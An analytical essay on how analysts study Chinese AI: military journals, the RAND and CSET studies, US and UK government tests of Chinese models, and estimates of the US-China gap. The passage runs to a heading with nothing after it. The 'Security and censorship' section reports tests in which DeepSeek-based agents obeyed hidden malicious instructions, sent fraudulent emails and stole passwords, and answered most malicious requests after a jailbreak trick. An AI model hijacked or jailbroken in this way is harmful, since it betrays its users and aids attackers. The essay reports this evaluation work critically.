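The losses look worse because analysts compare them with the 2000s and early 2010s, which many of them remember as the best years for open sources on China. In Mao's time, the CIA relied on refugees and on newspapers smuggled into Hong Kong. Much is still available. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles on military AI published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese armed forces. But censors decide what remains available, so a specialist cannot treat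 it as a fair sample of Chinese opinion.

Victor thinks the most important cause may be that Xi Jinping makes decisions with a smaller circle of people, so fewer academics and officials know what the leaders are thinking. If that is right, reopening every database would improve foreign knowledge of Chinese technology more than of Xi's intentions.

Morris fears that a shortage of texts will lead to more mirror-imaging. Morris has watched American colleagues play China in war games and, early in the conflict, attack Japanese or Philippine civilians or fire nuclear weapons first. Both moves contradict the cautious approach to escalation in Chinese military textbooks. Those textbooks were old, but the players could have read them, so the games are better evidence that too few people read the existing texts than that new ones would have changed the players' minds.

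### Reopening the translations and saving the originals

Morris proposes that Congress move the Open Source Enterprise from the CIA to the Library of Congress, as a "National Foreign Information Repository". Public universities, non-profit organisations and established think tanks could apply for access. Congress has considered similar ideas. One bill would have created a translation centre modelled on FBIS, with $80 million a year from 2022 to 2026, according to The Business Standard's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armory to respond to China*. In April 2024, Joaquin Castro's office (2024) announced another bill, which would have set up a centre to publish translations and train linguists. That bill is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Open Translation Center Act* (2024).

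Morris calls the new repository relatively cheap but gives no estimate. The earlier bill would have cost $400 million over five years, slightly more than the whole open-source budget for 2012. Sharing the government's existing translations should cost far less than commissioning new ones, so the price depends on which Congress wants. Morris argues convincingly that companies will not fill the gap, because few customers would pay for obscure military journals or provincial defence publications.

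To address copyright, Morris suggests publishing excerpts and summaries, or negotiating licences. Speeches, regulations and official announcements raise fewer copyright problems. Excerpts would help many readers, but they would make it harder to judge a document's emphasis, because a paragraph on AI means something different in a short order to commanders than on page 200 of a textbook.

Secrecy is the hardest of the three problems. Morris argues that taking the service away from the CIA would ease security concerns. But publishing a translation shows Beijing which documents Americans find useful, whoever runs the service. In 2023 other China analysts criticised two Washington think tanks for citing Chinese sources that Beijing then restricted. Victor suggests that the government consider concealing fragile sources even when they are technically public. Outsiders could then no longer check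 the government's claims, and Morris expects such checks to be one of the main benefits. It would be sensible to publish speeches and regulations, which Beijing wants people to read, and to limit access to sources that it might close.

Victor's own remedies depend less on Congress. Analysts can save web pages before censors delete or rewrite them, and libraries can buy paper copies in case online access disappears. Government, universities and companies could pool their holdings in public collections, perhaps with allied countries. Archives also let analysts compare versions of a document to see what officials removed. They cannot supply anything that China never published, but that matters less while so much published material goes unread. Victor thinks American intelligence agencies almost certainly underuse this material, and recommends regular training in where to look.

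### From a document to a judgement

A specialist has to do several things with a Chinese document before it can support a judgement about an AI programme. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites one such document, in which staff at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper and that people seldom digitised it. This caused errors and prevented other parts of the armed forces from using the data to train AI systems.

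To find the article, the specialist has to search in Chinese, using the terms that Chinese officers use, and then work out how much authority it has. Teachers at a naval college may well have handled such records, so they are credible witnesses to the problem, but they cannot speak for the whole navy or issue orders through their articles. The title of an official document often helps to show its authority. CSET (2025) listed its translations of two Chinese national standards on data for generative AI, both marked "Draft for Feedback". An analyst who missed those words might report a proposal as a rule that companies already had to follow.

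Translating terms consistently is hard. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. In the title of one of those draft standards, CSET translated it as "security" in the phrase for cybersecurity and as "safety" a few words later. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who sees only the English might think the Chinese drafters had distinguished between accidents and attacks. Bresnick quotes researchers at Tsinghua University who thought that "military intelligence in China is still in its infancy". They meant the military use of AI, for which Chinese has a different word from the one for spying. Someone who read only that sentence in English could easily conclude that Chinese spying was weak.

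The specialist next compares the article with official aims and with what the armed forces are buying. In its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the leadership told the military to speed up "intelligentization", its term for building AI into military operations. Tenders show whether units are acting on such instructions. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. A request from a naval unit for software to scan and label old records would support the complaint in the Dalian article and suggest that somebody was trying to fix the problem. It would not show that the unit had received the software.

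Finally, the specialist states how much confidence the evidence deserves, which differs from how likely a claim is to be true. From the Dalian article, a careful analyst might have high confidence that parts of the navy kept some of their data on paper in the early 2020s, but low confidence that this still delays naval AI in 2026. A later complaint from another college would raise confidence in the second claim. The absence of such a complaint would mean little, because the problem might have been solved or authors might no longer be allowed to mention it.

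### Georgetown's study of 59 articles

Bresnick searched CNKI for papers published between 2020 and 2022 whose titles or abstracts paired "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability" with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", or paired "weapon" with "artificial intelligence". After reading the titles and abstracts of all the results, Bresnick kept 130 relevant papers and read them in full. The study concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI, and Bresnick recorded the concerns and recommendations in each.

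Staff of the Chinese armed forces or their academies wrote 20 of the 59 papers. Engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. The other 11 came from companies without clear military links, a researcher at a ministry, and authors who gave no affiliation. More than three-quarters of the papers appeared in journals run by the military, the defence industry or other parts of the government.

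Most of the Chinese writers thought the United States was ahead in military AI, at a time when some American officials feared the opposite. They worried that China lacked combat data, because it had not fought a war for more than four decades and its exercises were less intense than real fighting. Some thought Chinese sensors were much worse than the best foreign ones. Others described data links that were too slow for drone video and barely worked under water. They also complained that different organisations were developing equipment without common standards, and that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter. Many doubted that commanders could trust systems whose decisions they could not explain.

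The search terms affected these findings. A search for papers on deterrence and strategic stability will turn up authors who worry that AI could start or escalate a war, so their share of the sample does not show how common that worry is among Chinese officers. The list also omitted "intelligentization", the military's own term, so the search would have missed papers that used it but not the ordinary phrase for artificial intelligence. The published list also puts the Chinese word for "deterrence" beside the English "nuclear weapons". Only someone who reads Chinese would notice this mismatch, though it may be only a printing error, and the search for "weapon" would have caught many of the nuclear papers anyway.

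Bresnick cautions that civilian academics may have had no access to secret projects, and that officers who did would have been unlikely to write about them. Censors could also have removed entire publications. Because open criticism of the armed forces can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as a sign that China lacked it. This is a reasonable way to read cautious authors, and CIA analysts had read a Soviet article on cybernetics in the same way. But it can exaggerate China's problems, since even the army with the best sensors wants better ones.

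Some authors also had reasons to exaggerate. Bresnick thinks they were unlikely to mislead deliberately, since they were writing for other Chinese experts. But those experts may include people who award money. One of the strongest complaints about Chinese sensors came from the vice chairman of a sensor industry association, who then asked for government funding. His account may be accurate, but a specialist would give more weight to the same complaint from an officer who had to use the sensors.

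The study therefore identifies problems that informed Chinese authors considered real and safe to discuss, but it cannot measure how far behind the Chinese armed forces were. This kind of evidence deserves attention because complaints by Soviet engineers were a good guide to the state of Soviet computers in the 1960s and 1970s. However, almost all of the Chinese papers are now at least four years old, and most predate the American chip controls of October 2022. Repeating the search might also be difficult. Bresnick used a snapshot of CNKI from 30 March 2023, and many foreign subscribers lost access that year.

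### RAND's study of AI in internal security

For RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, published in late 2026, Jake Rinaldi and Shanshan Mei chose sources for what they could reveal about policing, instead of collecting everything that matched a list of terms. They read professional journals published by the People's Armed Police (a paramilitary force), the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of State Security, along with planning documents and writings from the academies that train security officers. They then studied corruption investigations and unrest prevention in detail.

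They found that China's leaders were using AI to work around the divisions between security agencies. Xi had centralised political authority over internal security, but the police, intelligence, paramilitary and disciplinary bodies remained separate. Platforms that combine their data let central leaders see more and intervene earlier without reorganising them. The Ministry of Public Security had gone furthest and was profiling the whole population, while other agencies had narrower tools.

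RAND also described new weaknesses. If many agencies depend on one platform, its failure affects all of them. A system that tries to identify troublemakers before they act will wrongly flag more innocent people. Local officials still have strong reasons to manipulate the data they send to Beijing, just as some built computing centres that nobody used. A technical specialist could have predicted the first two problems from the system's design, but predicting the third requires knowing how officials win promotion and what happens to them when they report bad news.

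Another researcher with access could repeat Bresnick's search and count the results. RAND's selection depends more on the researchers' judgement, so critics could ask whether they overlooked sources that did not fit. But a keyword search counts a student's article the same as one by a ministry's planning staff, whereas Rinaldi and Mei could choose the authors closest to the decisions. Counting is useful for finding out how much Chinese engineers worry about data, but ten well-chosen documents may be more useful than a hundred search results for understanding why the leadership wants a system.

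The likely biases differ as well. Bresnick selected papers because they discussed obstacles, which makes Chinese military AI look weak. People writing in police journals have reasons to advertise successful systems, which could make Chinese policing look more capable than it is. An analyst who reads only these two studies might conclude that China is much better at AI for policing than for war. That may be true, since the police have vast amounts of everyday data and the armed forces have almost no combat data, but these two studies are not enough to prove it.

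### What language models can take over

In 2013 the CIA told the public to use machine translation, which was poor advice then for anyone who needed to understand a Chinese military journal but is much better advice now. Morris accepts that AI can increasingly translate such writing, and the 2024 bill would have made AI part of the proposed translation centre. AI can also read other languages, as the forecasting system did with Ethiopian election results in Amharic. An agency no longer needs to employ linguists mainly to translate routine documents into English.

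Language models can also sort documents much faster than people can. Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 130 are relevant. A specialist who reads 20 an hour would need 500 hours to read them all. If a model found 95% of the relevant ones and wrongly selected 2% of the others (both rates are invented), it would pass on about 320, which the specialist could read in 16 hours. The model would miss six or seven relevant papers, and whether that matters depends on which ones. An article about paper records at a naval college, for example, may look irrelevant to someone who doesn't know that the records were meant to train an AI system.

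Morris argues that people remain essential for three tasks: judging the importance of authors and publications, telling official doctrine from speculation, and translating military terms consistently. Morris offers arguments for this but no test results, and the claim about translation is the weakest. A model with a good glossary should translate terms more consistently across a thousand documents than a team of translators would. It could also learn much of what it needs for the first two tasks from published work, including Morris's own ranking of Chinese military journals. In 2024 Victor thought that AI tools could already compare official speeches and point out changes in wording, but could not replace an expert's knowledge of the context. Models have improved a great deal since then, so it would be useful for CSET or RAND to give one the same articles their researchers read and compare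 the results.

Specialists have a clearer advantage when the important information was never written down. At an unofficial meeting, Chinese officers suggested to Morris that no new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the main textbook on the subject, was coming. A model searching Chinese publications could have found only that no new edition had appeared. Such contact is becoming rarer as travel and exchanges decline, which reduces the specialists' advantage but makes their remaining contacts more valuable.

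Judging what an author may safely say depends partly on knowing the rules. Suppose that Chinese engineers published half as many complaints about military AI in 2026 as in 2022. A model that only counted complaints might report that the technology had improved. A specialist would also consider whether the new limits on military information had made the authors more careful, and a model given the right background would flag the same possibility. But neither could tell which explanation was right from the articles alone, without tenders, evidence from exercises or a frank conversation with one of the engineers.

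Agencies that hand the reading to language models will also have to find another way to train specialists. Wade Holland spent years at RAND translating articles about Soviet computers, and that routine work probably taught him which announcements to doubt. A new analyst who reads only the 320 abstracts a model has selected will see more relevant material but much less of the ordinary writing that makes an unusual document stand out.

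## DeepSeek and the testing of Chinese models

Besides reading Chinese documents, foreign governments can test Chinese open-weight models. The scores published by American and British government testers are now among the main public evidence of how far China trails in AI. Interest in such tests grew after DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, surprised observers on 20 January 2025 by releasing R1, a model that reasoned step by step and competed with o1, then the best model from the American company OpenAI. The following week Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

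### What outsiders could have known about DeepSeek

DeepSeek had published a good deal in English before then. In May 2024 it released V2, an open-weight language model. In August its engineers described a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips that its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built for AI research. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model in November. In late December it released V3 and reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips.

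Some China watchers noticed DeepSeek early. In November 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk called it the quiet leader of China's AI race and translated an interview that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had given to a Chinese business publication in July. Liang said that the company hired mostly young people from Chinese universities and that it was held back by the ban on advanced chips rather than by a lack of money. A reader of the interview would have known that a well-equipped Chinese laboratory was trying to build frontier models, but could not have predicted from it that a single release would shake the stock market.

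Other people who knew China well expected less. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who works from Chinese sources, told a Senate committee in September 2023 that China was "years, not months" behind in large language models (Ding 2023, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*). He had good reasons, as he and a colleague had found 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. The estimate may have been about right at the time, but R1 came out 16 months later, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1.

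Most claims that DeepSeek's rise was predictable were made after it happened. Three weeks after R1 appeared, Matthew Johnson argued in an article summarised in Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) that outsiders might have foreseen it from signs of official recognition. The government had named High-Flyer's technology arm a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023. In 2023, DeepSeek's Beijing branch was one of 30 main drafters of a plan for data security standards. Johnson also pointed to DeepSeek's closeness to leading research institutions and its network of experienced affiliates.

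These signs are real, but they would also have picked out many other companies. Hundreds of thousands of Chinese firms hold the "high-tech enterprise" label, which brings a lower tax rate. Recorded Future notes that China had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025. An analyst looking for ties to top universities would probably have chosen Baichuan, MiniMax, Moonshot or Zhipu, which all had founders from Tsinghua University in Beijing. A fair test of the method would require applying it to every company on the register in 2024 and counting the false alarms.

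### How the American government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, has published the most detailed tests of Chinese models. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump directed CAISI to evaluate these models. CAISI downloads a model's parameters and runs them on its own rented servers, so it does not have to send its private test questions to the developer. It uses the developer's recommended settings and repeats one or two of the developer's own tests to check for errors. It tests closed American models through their developers' online services.

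Many of the tasks require the model to work as an agent, using software tools over many steps. CAISI gives every model the same budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It then combines the results using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is:

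p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In CAISI's May 2026 test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (CAISI, 2026). That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time. CAISI put DeepSeek's lag at about eight months because its model scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about that long before.

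The latest full evaluation is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released the model on 16 June. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's software (ExploitBench) | 41 | not tested | 21 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 32 (estimated from a sample) | 39 |
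| Rewriting software tools in another programming language (PortBench) | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81 | 74 | 75 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 97 | 99 |

The Chinese models came close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics but scored far lower at hacking and at rewriting software. CAISI keeps the questions in PortBench, its software test, private, so developers cannot have trained their models on the answers. That may explain why the gap is much wider on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of similar skills. It can't fully explain the low scores, because the models also did badly on the hacking puzzles, which are public. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and about as good at hacking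 as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out about six months after the first and four months after the second.

Moonshot, another Beijing company, has done less well in CAISI's tests than on some public rankings. In late 2025 CAISI found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model to date. It slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics test, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking test, compared with GPT-5's 74%. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that its successor, Kimi K3, topped a well-known coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026.

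The newest of these results is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the British and American testers published a week after that launch. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, which the American models managed in 20 of 41 tasks on average. The testers also tested it in a simulated, undefended company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

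### Security and censorship

CAISI's first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were handling. Hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords in a simulated office. When testers used a common trick to get round refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

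GLM-5.2 did better, resisting all the publicly known hijacking attacks and refusing most openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused to develop a working attack when the task had no obviously malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the American models with their makers' extra filters switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, since people who download it would run it that way. The comparison is fair for those users, but not for customers of Z.ai's online service, which may add filters. Refusals also matter less in an open-weight model, because a skilled user can remove them.

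Of CAISI's work, the censorship tests most clearly require knowledge of China. Someone has to identify the Communist Party's positions, write questions that touch on them and recognise them in the answers. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese but only 7% in English, so a tester who knew no Chinese would have considered the model fairly open.

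CAISI has since stopped publishing such results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about this in August. In November, two House committees warned in a joint report that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

### Criticism of the comparisons

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which is good protection against picking them to get the results it wanted. But outsiders cannot check scores on private questions, and an advance commitment doesn't show that the tests were the right ones. A single score also hides differences between subjects, since V4 Pro was much closer to the frontier in mathematics than in hacking.

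Small decisions about method change the results. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics unless CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai. A fixed token budget disadvantages a model that uses many tokens to reach an answer, even if the model is cheap to run. In July CAISI also dropped a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%, so the change of tests may explain part of the apparent narrowing of the lag from eight months in May to six in July.

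The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that CAISI's May chart showed a widening gap, whereas an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant one. It also suggested that CAISI might have a political agenda. This suspicion has some basis, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had introduced the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that don't help American companies, such as its report in May that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests.

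Political control could do more harm by preventing publication of the test results. In June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results still came out in July. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the unit had a new name and no permanent director, and no longer published its research. Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

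### Estimates of the gap

Several other organisations have estimated the capability gap. Britain's AI Security Institute matched leading open-weight models, including Chinese ones, with earlier closed models, NDTV reports. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave a wider range, according to a Chinese digest, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CNAS's estimate still puts China behind, although the digest's headline describes American hawks as admitting defeat on two fronts.

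| Estimate | Date | Gap in months | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3 to 6 | Public ratings, benchmarks and expert opinion |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro's combined score |
| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 (4 for hacking) | GLM-5.2's combined score, counting from the matching American model |
| AI Security Institute, in NDTV | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 | Open-weight models matched with earlier closed ones |
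| CNAS, in Huxiu | 2026 | 3 to 12 | Review of capabilities in several fields |

The British institute put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so by its measure China has been catching up. Recorded Future's figure for May 2025 was lower, but it was based on different evidence, so it doesn't show that the gap has since widened. By all these estimates, the best public Chinese models trail by months, not years, but the estimates are too rough to settle whether the gap is four months or eight.

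The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends as much on the date of the measurement as on the method. It shrinks when a Chinese company releases a strong model, then grows until the next one. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The model had not changed, but American companies had released better ones.

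CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and a week to run a few hacking tests on Kimi K3. Automated tests might meet CNAS's deadline, but only if the testers prepared them before the release.

### What a test of a released model leaves out

A test of GLM-5.2 covers only the version that Z.ai released. Z.ai may have a better unreleased model, and customers may have improved the public one by training it on their own data. Outsiders have little other information about what happens inside Chinese AI companies. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* found that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws that its next model had found, and said it would publish future findings through state databases.

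Testers also depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their best models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that some analysts expected the rules to change as these models approached the frontier. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, Beijing has sent mixed signals. Xi has encouraged open source without conditions, while the planning ministry has tied it to compliance systems and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releases. Someone who knows how these bodies rank could judge which signal matters most. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, foreign governments would have to rely much more on such people.

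The scores are weak evidence of how much computing power China has. DeepSeek released no training code with R1, so nobody could use the model to verify which chips it was trained on. In mid-2025 RAND had counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei chips. In December 2026 Global Times' *China's full-stack AI ecosystem matures* described a China Telecom model trained entirely on 8,192 Huawei chips and another company's model trained on 50,000 Chinese ones. *Global Times* is a state newspaper and has good reason to celebrate this progress, but the same article quotes the founder of MiniMax giving the company's new model 50 out of 100 and blaming a shortage of computing power. That admission deserves more weight than the reported successes, although a founder who wants more chips also has a reason to complain.

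CNAS judged that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that the armed forces had not deployed them widely because the models used too much energy and responded too slowly. A benchmark could establish whether the models are capable of this work, but finding out how widely the armed forces use them, and why, requires studying tenders and military journals, as Bresnick and RAND's researchers have done.

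No test of a model can show what China's leaders want from AI. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival, but the article did not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one American specialist called the warning the strongest of its kind in such an authoritative publication, while other readers might take it as the journal's own view. The article's key term, *zhineng baofa*, can mean either an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, or a looser "burst" of intelligence.

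### Ding on invention and diffusion

Assessments of national technology usually count inventions, research spending and papers. Ding's main argument to the Senate in 2023 was that these measures miss diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary businesses, and that long-term economic growth depends more on it. A country can be good at inventing technology and poor at spreading it, as the Soviet Union was in the 1970s.

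Ding measured the difference by dividing the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion groups. China's average world rank was 13.8 for innovation, close to America's 11.9, but 47.2 for diffusion, against America's 26.9. Chinese firms also used cloud computing less than half as much as American firms in 2018. Only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, compared with 159 in the United States.

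The distinction is useful, but the numbers are old and depend on which indicators Ding put in each group. Most also describe earlier technologies, and a small firm can start using a language model much more easily than it can install industrial robots. Recorded Future agreed in 2025 that diffusion would probably decide who gained most from AI, but could not tell which country was ahead. China led in AI patents in many industries, though patents reflect invention more than everyday use. Ding also warned that the argument applied less to military power.

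Chinese models have spread abroad. The House Homeland Security Committee found them already in wide use across the American economy. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Japan's largest model is built on DeepSeek's V3 and that Singapore's flagship model uses an Alibaba model. This spread could give China influence and income, but it does not show that factories in Henan use AI well, which was Ding's concern.

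### Qian on ambitions and achievements

In a ChinaTalk essay of December 2026, Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked why so many Americans feared that China was winning when the tests kept showing it behind. Qian argued that they mistook ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for general trends. For example, they read a central policy document as a description of what China could already do, or treated a few famous researchers' return to China as a mass movement. Of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

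Qian treats electricity and data in the same way. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but power is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory, which remain scarce there. Qian's further point, that China has less electricity per person, is weaker because a data centre depends on spare local supply much more than on population size. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, so laboratories in both countries start from much the same, mostly Western, internet.

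Benchmarks may instead make China look weaker than it is. Foreign testers may not get the best performance from unfamiliar models, as the effect of Z.ai's prompt suggests. Test scores also leave out price, and CNAS found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than American equivalents on one marketplace. A company summarising a million routine documents may gain more from a cheap model than from one that can break into a browser. If Chinese laboratories have learned to do more with fewer chips, they could advance quickly once they get more chips.

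These arguments support a wider range of estimates, but they don't show that China is secretly ahead. Being cheap and widely used gives a model an advantage, but doesn't make it the most capable. The shortage of chips may well have made Chinese engineers more efficient, yet they still name it as their main constraint. Qian's case is strongest as a rule for reading evidence, and the rule applies to both countries, since an American company's announcement is no more an achievement than a Chinese ministry's plan.

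### How the lead limits a slowdown

The size of the gap affects policy because many people want to slow AI development to make it safer, and others reply that China would then overtake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay Qian quotes, that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian countries, chiefly China, and so should make the lead "as large as possible". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei was already arguing against giving China's AI industry a boost, because China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it would gain commercially from measures that held them back, though this does not make the argument wrong.

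A simple calculation shows how much depends on the estimate. Suppose the United States leads by L months, wants to keep a lead of at least M months, and slows its progress to a fraction r of the present speed while China carries on as before. It can keep this up for:

(L − M) / (1 − r) months

If M is three months and American companies work at half speed, a lead of eight months allows ten months of slower progress, while a lead of four months allows only two. Both leads fall within the range of current estimates, so a government cannot yet work out from them how long a slowdown could last.

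The calculation assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's. If Chinese companies rely partly on American ideas, or on distillation from American models, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer. The calculation also assumes that the lead should be measured by comparing the most capable public models. If it should be measured by the number of chips available to run them, the American lead may be much larger.

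Choosing M is even harder. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, any new Chinese model can serve as a reason not to slow down. NDTV reports that after Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that America could not risk holding AI back with excessive regulation. Ding had rejected this kind of argument in 2023, when America's lead looked much longer.

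The smallest lead the United States could safely accept depends partly on what Beijing would do with equal or better models and whether it would also slow down. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's short account added little detail. Testers can compare GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, but someone who knows how well Beijing has kept earlier agreements would have to judge how far to trust that promise.

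## China analysts inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to hire China analysts. The companies want to know what their Chinese rivals can do, and they also brief the officials who decide on chip exports and safety rules. Little is public about these analysts beyond their job advertisements and what a few senior colleagues have told interviewers and lawmakers.

### What Anthropic advertised for

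In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was looking for someone to follow AI abroad. The job listing, *Geopolitics Analyst, Policy*, includes most of the subjects that an assessment of a national programme needs to cover: computing power, energy, models, company strategies, investment, talent, adoption and government policy. It omits military use. The analyst would read foreign-language technical papers, financial disclosures and policy documents, write quick updates and long assessments, and brief officials and congressional staff. Anthropic wanted at least seven years' experience and offered $265,000 to $295,000 a year.

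Applicants did not need to have spent those seven years on China. Anthropic welcomed people from investment banks, consultancies and hedge funds, particularly if they had covered technology or Asia. Someone with that background could probably analyse a Chinese AI company's accounts, but might not know whether a ministry can make a province obey it.

Stored copies of the advertisement differ on how much Chinese the analyst needed. In February and March, Anthropic required strong Mandarin, with "reading ability most critical". In April it asked instead for skill in researching Mandarin-language sources and called the ability to read Mandarin "a strong plus". The company may have struggled to find good readers of Chinese, or decided that its own models could translate well enough. But the copy on an investment firm's job board in August still had the stricter wording, so it is not certain which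 version came last.

The post had closed by August. Anthropic may have filled or dropped it, and an advertisement cannot show who, if anyone, got the job, how well they read Chinese or how long they stayed.

A second post with a similar title, Anthropic's *Geopolitical Intelligence Analyst*, is a different job on the security team. The analyst assesses threats to the company's own staff, operations and intellectual property, and advises on matters such as employee travel and where to open offices. The post required five to eight years' experience and no foreign language, and paid $175,000 to $220,000. The top of that range was $45,000 below the lowest salary for the geopolitics post.

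### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

OpenAI has a Strategic Intelligence and Analysis team that covers geopolitical risks and the abuse of its products. OpenAI's job posting *Technical Intelligence Analyst* requires programming skills and three years' experience, but no knowledge of any particular country, and offers $198,000 to $320,000. Its posting *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* offers $288,000 to $425,000 to someone who will turn the wider department's findings into briefings and "compelling" stories for executives, officials and the public, and explain the limits of the evidence.

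Older OpenAI jobs were also defined by theme rather than country. One was for an analyst of the world's computing infrastructure, who would watch the behaviour of governments and large companies (OpenAI). Another, OpenAI's *Policy Research Scientist, Geopolitics*, was for a researcher on AI and international stability. This researcher would be free to publish, which would let outsiders check the work. Anthropic did not offer its geopolitics analyst that freedom.

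Google DeepMind seeks a "generalist with a breadth of abilities" for its *Researcher, Frontier Strategy & Governance* post and lists geopolitics among many useful fields. Of these posts, only Anthropic's geopolitics job called for knowledge of China. The other companies may employ China specialists under different titles, or buy advice from consultants, without advertising it.

### Two estimates from the summer of 2026

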